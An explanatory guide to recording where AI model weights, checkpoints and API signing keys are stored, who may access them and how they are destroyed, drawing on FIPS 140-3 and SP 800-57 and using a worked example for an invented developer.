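# Documenting the Lifecycle and Access Rules for Model Weights, Checkpoints and API Signing Keys

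## What weights, checkpoints and API signing keys are, and how they are used

Model weights, checkpoints and API signing keys are among the few files that a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, could replace only at great expense or could never take back once somebody else had them. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and checkpoints are saved states of a model during training. API signing keys are the private keys used to sign the tokens that the company's API, the interface through which customers' programs reach the model, accepts as genuine. Documenting the lifecycle and access rules for these assets means recording where each one is stored, who may use it, how it may be changed or moved elsewhere, how the company destroys it, and what evidence remains afterwards.

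### Weights

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions become good. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a guide for general readers, defines weights as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. The program code is short by comparison, so most of what distinguishes one model from another is in the weights.

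That is why a thief who copies the weights can use the model. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), an American research organization, listed only two other things the thief would need: computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token here is a fragment of a word), and the architecture, or arrangement of the layers, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Producing the weights costs far more than copying them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Even running a large model today requires expensive hardware.

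Anyone who has the weights file can also change it. Some of a developer's safeguards, such as habits of refusal, are trained into the weights, while filters, monitoring and account bans operate outside them. Someone running a copy on their own machine avoids the filters, monitoring and bans, and can remove the trained refusals through further training or direct editing. In a CBS News report on open-weight models, which developers publish deliberately, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared such a model to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Someone who steals a closed model has no right to do this but has the same technical ability.

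### Checkpoints

Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, some of which fail during the run. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which ran for 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) and hit a failure every 2.8 hours. The training software therefore saves the state of the run at intervals, as checkpoints, and resumes from the last one after a crash. Engineers also use checkpoints to roll back a run that has gone wrong or as starting points for other training. For some of these uses, the software saves a checkpoint at every step.

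A checkpoint holds more than the weights. The list in *FastPersist* (2024) also includes the position in the training data, the schedule for the learning rate and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight at each step. The optimizer's share is the largest. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, give the arithmetic for a common setup. Let Φ be the number of weights. The working copy uses 16-bit numbers, so it takes 2Φ bytes. The optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight, at four bytes apiece:

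2Φ + (4Φ + 4Φ + 4Φ) = 14Φ bytes

Running a model with a trillion weights requires 2 terabytes of data, and resuming its training requires 14. Maurya and colleagues measured a similar ratio in their 13-billion-parameter model, which had 25 GB of weights and 148 GB of optimizer data.

The "optimizer data" in the formula contains a complete copy of the weights, at higher precision than the copy used to answer users. Some checkpoints also hold a further copy in the form of a moving average of the weights. *Goku* (2025), which describes a family of image and video models, lists this average among the data its training software saves. An access rule that covered only the files labeled "weights" would therefore miss at least one full copy of the model.

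A checkpoint can consist of many files and exist in several places. Maurya and colleagues counted 204 files for the 13-billion-parameter model. Saving also creates copies. In *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), the weights pass from GPU memory to ordinary memory and then to disk. Han and colleagues' system deliberately spreads copies further, keeping frequent small updates in a machine's own memory and in a neighboring machine's memory, and less frequent full saves in remote storage. It clears the old copies in memory only once the matching full save is safe. It does this to free up memory, so the deletion shouldn't be taken for secure erasure. The system is a research prototype that they tested on 16 GPUs, and a frontier developer's system may look different.

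*LLMTailor* (2026) describes a tool that rebuilds a complete training state from several partial checkpoints, so partial checkpoints that look harmless individually may together amount to a complete one. An intermediate checkpoint can also be more dangerous than the finished model, since one saved before safety training may readily answer requests that the released model refuses.

### Derived copies

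People make many versions and copies of a useful model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, produces a second full set of weights. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves when the two run together, and it does nothing on its own. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the file size, often with little loss of quality, and the smaller file is easier to steal. Copies are also kept as backups and on inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. A busy service runs many of these servers, and each needs the weights in its memory.

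RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways around a company's main defenses. An attacker could steal a forgotten quantized version of a model from a test machine even if the original weights are well protected.

Distilled versions are harder to classify. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. When developers distill their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones, the results belong with the other derived copies. But an outsider can also distill a model through the API, without access to the weights. US agencies allege that six China-based companies did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Storage rules don't prevent this, so the relevant controls are those on API outputs.

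### The cryptography in brief

*Encryption* scrambles data so that nobody can read it without the decryption key. It protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the processor needs them in readable form to compute with them.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 32 bytes long. If a single weight changes, the hash changes completely. A company that records a checkpoint's hash when it creates the checkpoint can later check that the contents are the same. Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash doesn't show who made the file.

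*Digital signatures* supply that evidence. The signer creates them with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone can have the linked public key, which can only be used to check signatures.

The *KEK* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *key-encryption key* as a key for encrypting or decrypting other keys. Typically, one key encrypts the weights and a key-encryption key encrypts that key. Replacing the key-encryption key then means re-encrypting only the weights' key, which is a few bytes long, rather than terabytes of weights.

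A *hardware security module (HSM)* is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and performs operations with them without releasing them. A server sends data to the HSM and gets back a signature. An intruder therefore cannot copy the key, but one who takes over an authorized server can keep requesting signatures until someone notices. An HSM cannot protect weights this way because they are far too large, and using them would mean running the whole model inside the device.

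All of this depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to break the cryptography. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Otto connected the advisory with results that Anthropic had just published, but a US official said the advisory concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Officials did not claim that anyone had broken current encryption, and a joint statement by the NSA and two other government bodies denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

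A break in the underlying cryptography would affect signing keys and weights differently. If a signature algorithm were broken, an attacker could forge tokens without stealing a key until the company changed algorithms. If the method for agreeing on encryption keys were broken, an eavesdropper could read weights recorded in transit years earlier, and no later upgrade could protect those recordings. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later.

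### One API request

The following example shows a common design and does not describe any particular developer's system.

1. A customer's program sends its API key, a long random string, to the developer's identity service. The service looks up the account.
2. The identity service writes a token. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, set out the usual format, a compact way of passing claims between two parties. The claims here include the issuer (the identity service), the subject (the customer's account), the audience (the API for which the token is meant) and an expiry time.
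3. The identity service has the token signed with the private API signing key, ideally inside an HSM, and returns it to the program.
4. The program sends the token to the API together with its prompt.
5. The API checks the signature with the public key. It should also check the algorithm, the issuer, the subject and the audience, all of which are on the list of good practice by Sheffer (2020), in *JWT BCP*.
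6. If everything matches, the API passes the prompt to an inference server, the model produces an answer, and the API returns it and charges the account.

In step 5 the API does not look at the customer's API key. It never asks the identity service whether this customer really logged in, because the signature stands in for that question. So somebody with the private signing key can skip the first three steps, write a token with any account as its subject, and sign it. The signature is mathematically perfect, and the API has no means of telling the forgery from the real thing. Every account whose tokens that key signs is open to the attacker, including staff accounts if the company uses one key for both. One trace may remain, which is that the API accepted a token that the identity service has no record of issuing. (Some services look up the customer's API key in a database at every request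 and sign nothing. There the database takes the place of the signing key as the thing to protect.)

A stolen customer API key lets a thief do much less, because it carries only that customer's permissions, and the customer is billed for its use. The trade in such keys is still large. A decoy AI service set up by the security company Symantec drew more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them attempts with stolen API keys, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that some sellers of stolen AI accounts promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the first one. This guarantee suggests that blocking works on individual accounts but has not closed the market.

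### What a company can take back

An API accepts tokens signed with a signing key only because it trusts the matching public key. If the signing key is stolen, the company can remove that public key from the API's trusted list. Every token signed with the stolen key then stops working, including genuine ones, and customers need new tokens, which is disruptive but feasible. Revocation does not undo anything the intruder has already read or done.

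Stolen weights don't depend on such a list, because they run on the thief's own hardware with no connection to the developer. Further copies cost almost nothing. RAND describes at least one leading model, arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked". The same goes for a stolen checkpoint, and the thief can also resume training where the developer left off. The one exception is when the thief has only an encrypted copy. The loss is then not final as long as the developer controls every copy of the decryption key.

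A company that accidentally destroys a signing key can generate another the same day, but if it destroys the only copy of its weights, it has to pay for the training again.

### Six stages of an asset's life

The rules for an asset have to cover six stages. The entries below are typical examples.

| Stage | Weights | Checkpoint | API signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | A training run finishes | The training software saves the state of a run | An HSM generates the key pair |
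| Storage | Encrypted files and backups | Memory of the training machines, then remote storage | Inside the HSM, with a protected backup |
| Use | Inference servers load the weights and answer requests | Engineers resume, roll back or test a run | The identity service requests signatures on tokens |
| Output | Transfer to another data center or a cloud partner | Copy to a researcher's machine or an outside tester | None for the private key, apart from its backup; the public key circulates freely |
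| Modification | Fine-tuning, quantization | Merging, or re-dividing the files for a different number of machines | Change of permissions; a new key replaces the old one |
| Destruction | Deletion of every copy, or of every copy of the decryption key | The same, often on an automatic schedule | Zeroization, the unrecoverable erasure of the key |

The lifecycle branches when an engineer fine-tunes a model. The original stays unchanged, and the fine-tuned model becomes a new asset that starts at the top of the table and is copied and eventually destroyed separately.

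### Policy, record, register and log

Four kinds of document cover these stages, and people often use their names loosely. Suppose a company has a *policy*, or general rule, that staff delete intermediate checkpoints 90 days after a training run ends unless a manager approves an exception. The *lifecycle record* applies that rule to one asset. For checkpoint 40 of a certain run, it names the custodian (the person responsible for the checkpoint), notes that there is no exception, and gives June 1 as the deletion date. The *asset register* lists where the copies are: on the training cluster, in a backup center and on a test server. The *log* records what happened, which is that the storage software deleted the copies on the cluster and in the backup center on June 1.

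Comparing the register with the log shows that a third copy is still on the test server. Someone reading only the log would see two successful deletions on the right day and would not know about the third copy.

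## What a complete record says about each asset

Someone who has never seen an asset should be able to learn from its lifecycle record where the copies are, which are readable, and who could have taken one out. Makers of cryptographic products have long had to publish similar details about their keys in a document called a security policy, and an AI developer can borrow most of its fields. Weights also need some fields that keys don't, mainly because companies copy and change weights far more often than keys.

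### The security policy under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software, such as HSMs, that holds keys and computes with them. A laboratory tests the module against one of four levels, which are separate from RAND's Security Levels for AI systems. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which run the validation program together, then decide whether to issue a certificate. The vendor must also publish a security policy for the module. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) Security Policy Requirements* (Hawes, Calis and Crombie, 2023), better known as SP 800-140B Rev. 1, sets out what that policy must contain.

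A developer that writes "FIPS-validated HSM" in a record should add the certificate number and which version of FIPS 140 it means, because the versions are easy to confuse and a reader may need to look up the certificate's status. FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2, and NIST's transition plan scheduled the last FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a "historical" list in September 2026, after which federal agencies should not buy those modules for new systems. FIPS 140-3 takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. ISO published a new edition of that standard in 2025, but Hawes and colleagues specify the 2012 edition as corrected in 2015, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* still refer to their document in an entry for April 2026.

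A security policy has twelve parts in a fixed order, and the ninth covers the secrets. The standard calls them *sensitive security parameters*. They include critical ones, such as private keys, which outsiders must neither read nor change, and public ones, such as public keys, which anyone may read but outsiders must not change. For these the vendor has to give:

- the storage area, the format there (encrypted or plaintext) and the persistence (dynamic or static, roughly whether the secret sits in working memory or in permanent storage);
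- the methods of input and output, electronic or manual;
- the type and strength of the secret, and where and how the module generates it;
- any related secrets;
- the method of zeroization, the rationale for it, and whether an operator can start it.

The fourth part covers access rights. For every service the module offers, such as signing, the vendor lists the roles that may use it and each role's rights to the secrets involved.

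The older text asked vendors for a key's "storage technique" and whether the key was imported or exported. Hawes and colleagues instead ask for the storage area, format and persistence, and for the method of import or export, which makes it harder to give a true but uninformative answer. They also tell vendors to mark parts that don't apply and to enter "None" if no components are excluded from the module's boundary, because a blank can mean either that there is nothing to report or that nobody checked.

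Vendors submit much of this as structured data, with fixed relations between the tables, and update the policy by editing the data and generating a new version. An AI developer could do the same, and software could then check that every asset in the access matrix also has a lifecycle record, which is tedious to do by eye across hundreds of checkpoints.

Documenting all this takes work. *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020), by atsec, a company that works on FIPS 140 evaluations, counts 312 items of vendor evidence at Level 3, compared with 219 under FIPS 140-2. The additions include end-of-life procedures for modules and zeroization of every unprotected secret, whereas FIPS 140-2 covered only the critical ones.

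### One row from a cloud HSM

AWS KMS, Amazon's key management service, keeps customers' keys in HSMs that the customers never touch directly. Amazon Web Services' *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) covers the HSM behind the service, which meets Level 3. The row below is for the "HSM Backing Key", which the device uses to encrypt or sign at a customer's request. An API signing key that a developer created in AWS KMS would take this form.

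| Column | Entry in the policy | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name and type | HSM Backing Key (HBK), CSP/PSP | A critical parameter, with a public half if it is a key pair |
| Strength | 256 bits for AES; 128–256 bits for ECDSA; others for RSA and HMAC | How much work it would take to break |
| Security function | AES GCM, RSA, ECDSA, HMAC (A1908) | The algorithms that use it, and the number of the certificate for their tests |
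| Generation | Internally using DRBG, or imported from another member of a Domain | The HSM's random generator makes it, or another HSM in the same group supplies it |
| Input and output | Encrypted with the Domain Key, electronically | It crosses the edge of the device only in encrypted form |
| Establishment | N/A | The HSM does not negotiate it with another party |
| Storage | Volatile memory | It disappears when the power goes off |
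| Zeroization | Overwrite with all zeros | |
| Related keys | Input for deriving the DEK | The HSM computes a data encryption key from it |

The storage entry needs to be read together with the output entry. When a host in the key service requests a new backing key, the HSM generates one, encrypts it under a key derived from the domain key, and returns the encrypted copy. When the host later needs a signature, it sends that copy back to the HSM, which decrypts it and signs. The key therefore spends most of its life encrypted outside the HSM, in a location the row does not list. Overwriting the HSM's memory with zeros leaves the outside copy intact, and any HSM that holds the domain key can still decrypt it. This is reasonable in a device's policy, because the maker is responsible only for what happens inside the device, but the key's owner has to know about both copies.

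The "related keys" field in this row shows which keys protect others. The domain key protects the backing keys, and another key protects the domain key when it moves between HSMs. Someone who stole a domain key and the encrypted copies of its backing keys could read all of those backing keys.

For access rights, the policy defines five codes:

- **G**, generate: the module makes the secret.
- **R**, read: the secret leaves the module.
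- **W**, write: somebody imports or updates it.
- **E**, execute: the module computes with it.
- **Z**, zeroize: the module erases it.

Here are two of the services that involve the backing key, with the rights abbreviated to their letters:

| Service | Roles | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Create | KMS-FE, KMS-C, Admin | G, R, E, Z |
| Sign | KMS-FE, KMS-C, Admin | R, E, Z, W |

The KMS-FE role is for front-end computers that act for customers, KMS-C is for internal computers that act for administrators, and Admin is for Amazon employees. Every operator, human or machine, signs its commands with its own key.

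The Sign row lists R among its rights, even though a signature doesn't reveal the key. The row gives a single set of rights for the backing key, the domain key, a session key and the state of the random generator, so a reader cannot tell which right applies to which secret. Amazon Web Services also notes that the HSM can require several people or several roles for most services, but the rows for Create and Sign don't show how Amazon has set this requirement.

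Marvell (2026) does better on the first point. Its policy covers the LS2, an HSM on a card. *Microsoft Integrates Marvell NIST FIPS 140-3 Level-3 Compliant LiquidSecurity HSMs into Azure* (StorageNewsletter) reports that Microsoft uses Marvell's LiquidSecurity family of HSMs in its Azure cloud. For each service, the policy lists the role and a separate code for each secret. For example, when the chief administrator manages the card's partitions, the entry is "G,E" for the master encryption key but only "E" for the public key that checks firmware updates. An AI developer's matrix should likewise have a separate cell for each combination of role and asset, and should record how many approvals the system actually requires.

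### Carrying the fields over

**Storage, format and persistence.** These fields apply unchanged to a signing key. Weights need separate entries for each storage area, because a model that is encrypted on disk is readable in an inference server's memory. Recording only "encrypted" under format would be wrong for the server. Checkpoints also need an entry for the temporary copies that the training software makes in memory before writing to disk.

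It also helps to record the specific type of storage medium, because "disk" is too vague for anyone who later has to erase the copy. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources*, which explain when a vendor must retest a module after changing its parts, treat a larger solid-state drive of the same type as equivalent. They require complete retesting after a change from a hard disk to a solid-state drive. They also require it after a change between certain types of solid-state drive, including a new test of zeroization.

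**Input and output.** The record should list each permitted route in or out, the form in which the asset travels and the approval it needs. A signing key may have only one route, an encrypted transfer to a backup. Weights have several, such as transfers to other data centers, shipments of drives and copies for outside testers. The record should also cover the API's answers, since they reveal something about the model, though limiting them requires a different sort of rule from a ban on copying files. Input is easy to forget, but a checkpoint that arrives from a partner or a repair job could have been altered, so the record should state who compares its hash with the original before training resumes.

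**Generation and related assets.** An HSM vendor describes the random generator that produced a key. For weights, the equivalent is the training job, with its date, code version and starting point. Under related assets, the record should name the key-encryption key for each stored copy and anything else that depends on that key. If one key protects both an old checkpoint and the current model, destroying it to delete the checkpoint would also destroy the model.

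**Destruction.** The requirement for a rationale is worth keeping. "Delete the file" is a method, and asking why it should work leads to the backups and to the type of drive. In Amazon's row there is only the method, but a sentence above the table adds that powering off the module zeroizes everything in it, and volatile memory is the reason. Weights in accelerator memory might get a similar entry. Weights on a drive could not. (A later section compares methods of erasure.)

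FIPS 140-3 also distinguishes erasure by a device from erasure by a person. At Level 1, an operator may zeroize secrets by following a procedure, and the policy must then contain the steps. From Level 2 upward, the module must indicate when zeroization is complete, according to atsec. Most deletion of weights is closer to the Level 1 case because an engineer or a script works through a list of locations, and that list should be written down.

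The record also needs to cover automatic destruction. On Marvell's card, too many wrong passwords lock the chief administrator out, and the card zeroizes itself at the next restart. Losing an API signing key this way would be a nuisance, but if the card held the only copy of the key-encryption key for a model's weights, the company could lose the model. Amazon's HSM, by contrast, has a Wipe command that needs no login but fails until an authorized operator has removed every group of keys from the device. A record for weights should list both the automatic triggers and the conditions that block destruction.

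**Access rights.** The five codes work for weights with slight changes of meaning. G means finishing a training run, W means changing a file in place, E means running the model, Z means destroying a copy, and R means outputting a copy. For R, it helps to specify whether the copy leaves encrypted or readable, because Amazon uses one code for both.

### Where the analogy with keys fails

A lifecycle record gives the location of each copy of a particular model, which would help a thief. The developer therefore has to keep the record internal and control who reads it. An HSM's security policy can be public without harming anyone because it covers every unit of that product and lists kinds of keys rather than individual keys.

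Since weights don't fit in an HSM, they also lack a natural boundary. A vendor can draw one around the chip that holds a 32-byte signing key. For a terabyte of weights spread over a data center there is no such chip, and the list of authorized storage areas has to serve as the boundary. (Size has one advantage for the defender. Moving 1 TB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, while a stolen key fits in a single message. A limit on the volume of output is a meaningful rule for weights and a pointless one for keys.)

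A company may keep two or three copies of a signing key, and a busy model can have more than a hundred. The record therefore needs a *number of copies*, given as the maximum allowed, because the actual number changes as inference servers are added and removed with demand. The asset register lists the actual copies, and the EU's code of practice for AI models also calls for a similar registry. If the register lists more copies than the record allows, someone has to find out why.

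A key should never change, so any alteration is a fault or an attack, but engineers change weights on purpose. When a file differs from the one on record, the record has to show whether the change was intended, and four fields help with this. The *version* identifies the asset, the *parent* is the asset it was made from, and the *hash* ties the record to an exact set of numbers. *Permitted modifications* lists what engineers may do and whether the result counts as a new asset. The company should compute the hash from the unencrypted contents, because re-encrypting a file under a new key changes the encrypted file but not the model. Dividing a checkpoint among more machines changes the hash of every file in it, even though the weights are the same. It's simplest to treat the re-divided checkpoint as a new version with the old one as its parent.

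The most serious difference is that hardware enforces use without output, or E without R, for a key in an HSM but normally not for weights. An inference server normally decrypts the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that run the model, where anyone with full control of the server can read them. For weights, E without R therefore depends on software and people, and it holds only as long as the server is configured correctly. Confidential computing is meant to give weights a guarantee closer to the HSM's, and a later section looks at how well it does.

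The last three additions concern running an organization more than the nature of weights. A security policy lists roles but no names, because the vendor cannot know who will work for the buyer, so a lifecycle record needs a *custodian* who answers for the asset. It also needs a field for *exceptions*, each with an end date, or people will grant them by email and forget them. And it needs a *review date*, because records go out of date quickly, even in this heavily regulated field. NIST's *Certificate #4703* for Marvell's LS2 runs from June 2024 to June 2029 and covers firmware 10.02, but the policy Marvell published in August 2026 is for firmware 10.23. A buyer who filed the two together would have a valid certificate and a current policy for different versions of the product. Amazon's policy describes firmware 1.8.104, but sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* (2026) shows that version 2.4.0 of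 the same HSM was on the list of modules under test by May 2026. NIST also revised its guidance on the standard four times in 2026.

The template then has fifteen fields.

| Field | What to enter | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Version and parent | Name of this version; the asset it came from | Added |
| Custodian | A named person or role, and a deputy | Added |
| Generation | The job or device that created it, and the date | FIPS 140-3 |
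| Hash | Computed from the readable contents | Added |
| Storage areas | Every authorized place, with the medium | FIPS 140-3 |
| Format | Encrypted or readable, for each place | FIPS 140-3 |
| Persistence | Working memory or permanent storage, for each place | FIPS 140-3 |
| Number of copies | The permitted maximum | Added |
| Related assets | Key-encryption keys, derived versions, public keys | FIPS 140-3 |
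| Input and output | Routes, form of the copy, approval | FIPS 140-3 |
| Permitted modifications | What engineers may change, and whether a new asset results | Added |
| Destruction | Method for each place, rationale, who or what can start it, due date | FIPS 140-3, except the due date |
| Access rights | One code for each role and asset | FIPS 140-3 |
| Exceptions | What, until when, who approved | Added |
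| Review date | The next date on which the custodian checks the record | Added |

### A completed record for an invented developer

Quillmere is an invented company, and everything about it below is made up for illustration. Its model, Tern, has 500 billion parameters, which Quillmere stores as 16-bit numbers of 2 bytes each:

500 billion × 2 bytes = 1,000 billion bytes = 1 TB

A checkpoint needs 14 bytes per parameter, as in the previous section (working copy, master copy and the optimizer's two averages):

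500 billion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 7,000 billion bytes = 7 TB

This assumes an optimizer with two averages at 32 bits, no compression, and nothing else large in the file. Leaving out the working copy, which the software can recreate from the master copy, saves 2 bytes per parameter and reduces the total to 6 TB. Keeping a moving average of the weights at 32 bits adds 4 bytes per parameter and raises the total to 9 TB. If the optimizer stores its two averages at 8 bits, the total falls to 8 bytes per parameter, or 4 TB. Because the result depends so much on these assumptions, a record should give the measured size and use the formula as a check. A 1 TB file labeled "checkpoint" is probably a mislabeled copy of the weights alone if the formula gives 7 TB.

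Quillmere serves Tern from up to 60 groups of servers. Each group splits one copy across the memory of its accelerators, because no single chip can hold it, and keeps an encrypted copy on local drives for quick restarts. With the original and a backup, that makes up to 122 copies, or 122 TB. The company also keeps 12 checkpoints in two places each, which adds 24 checkpoint copies and 168 TB. Every checkpoint contains the weights twice, once in each precision. Quillmere therefore has up to 122 + 48 = 170 complete sets of Tern's weights, more than a quarter of them in checkpoints.

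The next table shows the records for the weights, one of the twelve checkpoints and the API signing key. Access rights follow separately.

| Field | Weights | Checkpoint | API signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and parent | Tern 2.1, fine-tuned from Tern 2.0 | Tern 2 run, step 180,000; continues from step 175,000 | Key 07, successor to key 06 |
| Custodian | Head of model security; one deputy | Head of training; one deputy | Head of identity systems; one deputy |
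| Generation | Fine-tuning job, November 3, 2026 | Training software, September 14, 2026 | Inside HSM A, November 20, 2026 |
| Hash | One for each file, and one for the list of files | One for each file, and one for the list of files | Of the public key only |
| Storage areas | Main store, backup center and local drives of inference servers (all solid-state); accelerator memory | Checkpoint store (solid-state); backup center (hard disks) | HSM A; HSM B; offline backup |
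| Format | Encrypted on drives, readable in accelerator memory | Encrypted in both places; readable in cluster memory while a job uses it | Readable only inside the HSMs; backup encrypted |
| Persistence | Permanent on drives, temporary in memory | Permanent, apart from jobs in progress | Permanent |
| Number of copies | At most 122 (122 TB) | 2 (14 TB) | 3 (about 100 bytes) |
| Related assets | Key-encryption key W-21; an 8-bit version with its own record (0.5 TB) | Key-encryption key C-180, used for nothing else | Public key on the API's trusted list |
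| Input and output | Encrypted transfer to listed inference sites; anywhere else needs dual authorization | No output from the training cluster without dual authorization; hash check on return | Encrypted transfer to HSM B or the backup, with dual authorization |
| Permitted modifications | None in place; fine-tuning and quantization create new assets | Re-division for other machines, as a new version | Change of permissions, with dual authorization |
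| Destruction | Destroy every copy of key W-21, delete the files, restart the servers to clear memory; no date set | Destroy every copy of key C-180, then delete the files; due December 29, 2026 | Remove the public key from the API's list, then zeroize both HSM copies and the backup; due when key 08 takes over |
| Exceptions | None | Keep until February 26, 2027, to investigate a training fault; head of security approved | None |
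| Review date | March 1, 2027 | February 26, 2027 | February 20, 2027 |

The checkpoint's due date is 90 days after the run ended on September 30, under a rule like the one in the previous section. The exception overrides that date, and its review falls on the day it ends so that it cannot become permanent without anyone noticing. For the signing key, a fuller record would add its cryptoperiod and current state, which the next section explains.

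The public key appears under related assets because it needs its own kind of protection. An attacker who could add a public key to the API's trusted list could generate their own key pair and sign tokens with it, without stealing Quillmere's private key. In FIPS terms, the list is a public parameter, which anyone may read but almost no one may change.

The access matrix uses the five letters plus C, for making another copy inside authorized storage. HSM vendors need C less, but Quillmere's servers make such copies every day. R means outputting an encrypted copy, and no role may output any of the three assets in readable form. A 2 after a letter means the operation needs dual authorization.

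| Role | Weights | Checkpoint | API signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian and deputy | C, R2, Z2 | C, R2, Z2 | G2, R2, W2, Z2 |
| Training engineer | G, E | G, C, E | None |
| Production service accounts | C, E (inference service only) | None | E (identity service only) |
| Server administrator | None; could read accelerator memory | None; could read cluster memory during a job | None; could request signatures through the identity server |
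| Research agent's service account | None | E, through the test service only | None |

The administrator's row shows what administrators could do with the assets, since they control the machines on which the assets are in use. Companies are most tempted to leave this row out because no rule gives administrators any rights to the assets, but their actual access matters more than their formal rights. Recording that access gives Quillmere a reason to log administrators' sessions or to require a second person for work on inference servers.

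The research agent is an AI system that runs experiments for the training team. Quillmere gives it its own account so that it can have fewer permissions than an engineer. Under an engineer's login, it would have inherited the right to create and copy checkpoints, and the log would have shown the engineer's name for everything it did. The agent submits questions to a test service, which runs the checkpoint and returns the answers, so the agent never has access to the machine where the weights are readable. This is similar to how an HSM protects a key, but the guarantee is weaker because it relies on software. A named engineer owns the account, which expires when the experiment ends. The agent can't count as one of the two approvers for any operation, because dual authorization requires two people, and an engineer who could have the agent approve a request would in effect be approving it alone.

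## How standards govern the life of a signing key

Quillmere's record for API signing key 07 names a custodian, three storage areas and a method of destruction, but it doesn't show what the company may do with the key on a given day. Key managers determine that with a small set of named states, usually taken from SP 800-57, NIST's guideline on managing cryptographic keys. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies, but other organizations can choose to follow it.

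*Recommendation for Key Management*, Part 1, Revision 5 (Barker, 2020) defines the key states and is the latest final version. The draft Revision 6 (Barker and Barker, 2025), on which NIST took comments until February 5, 2026, adds quantum-resistant signature algorithms and a section on storing keys, and it keeps a chapter on key states. A developer writing a record now should cite Revision 5, as Encryption Consulting's vendor guide, *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, also advises. The rules below come from Revision 5.

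### The six states

| State | Permitted use | Trigger | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | Only a test that the private key matches its public key | An HSM generates the key | HSM, approvers, hash of the public key |
| Active | Signing | The activation date arrives, or the custodian puts the key into use | Start of the cryptoperiod |
| Suspended | No signing for now | Staff suspect a theft and need time to investigate, or the key's owner is away | Reason, who decided, deadline for a decision |
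| Deactivated | No new signatures; the public key may still check old ones | The cryptoperiod ends, or another key takes over | Time of the last signature, name of the successor |
| Compromised | No signing; the public key may check old signatures under close control | An outsider has, or may have, read or altered the key | When staff found out, earliest possible date of the theft, whom the company told |
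| Destroyed | None | Nobody needs the key any longer | Each copy, the method, a witness |

Barker recommends recording the date and time of transitions. Most other entries in the last column are suggestions for an API signing key, chosen so an investigator could reconstruct events later. Only a suspended key can return to active use.

The private and public keys in a signing pair change state at different times. Barker requires the owner to destroy the private key at the end of its cryptoperiod, since it has no use after its last signature, so it skips the deactivated state. The public key enters that state because the API still has to check tokens that customers already hold. A record with one "state" field for the pair will be wrong during this time, so each key needs its own field.

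After destroying a key, its owner may keep a record of the key's name, dates and history for auditors. If it turns out years later that somebody had copied the key before its destruction, that belongs in the record too.

Barker also advises against archiving private signature keys and treats backups of them as an exception for owners who could not distribute a new public key in time. A certificate authority might be one such owner. Quillmere controls the API's list of trusted public keys and can replace a signing key the same day. It already has a copy in a second HSM. Its offline backup of key 07 is therefore hard to justify, and the custodian decides not to make one for key 08.

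### How long a key may sign

Barker recommends a maximum cryptoperiod of about one to three years for a private signature key. The public key may stay in use for longer. A limit reduces the number of signatures that a single theft throws into doubt and gives an intruder less time to get past the key's protection. It also gives a codebreaker less material to analyze and keeps a company from relying on an algorithm for longer than experts expect it to be safe. For an API signing key, theft is the main day-to-day danger, since nobody is known to be able to work out a modern private key from its signatures.

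Barker gives a maximum lifetime for a key and a list of factors to consider, but no formula. The factors include the number of copies, the number of transactions, staff turnover and the environment in which the key operates. An API signing key is online all day, may sign thousands of tokens a minute, and could give a thief access to every customer's account. These are good reasons to limit its lifetime to months instead of years. Quillmere chooses 120 days, though another company could defend 60 or 200.

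### Policy and practice statement

Part 2 of SP 800-57, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2019), covers the organization that manages the keys. The 2019 edition is current and final, although NIST has been reviewing it since July 2025. It distinguishes a *key management policy*, which sets out what the organization requires and who is responsible, from a *practice statement*, which gives the procedures for carrying out the policy. NIST explained in the 2005 edition that practices change more often because they are more specific.

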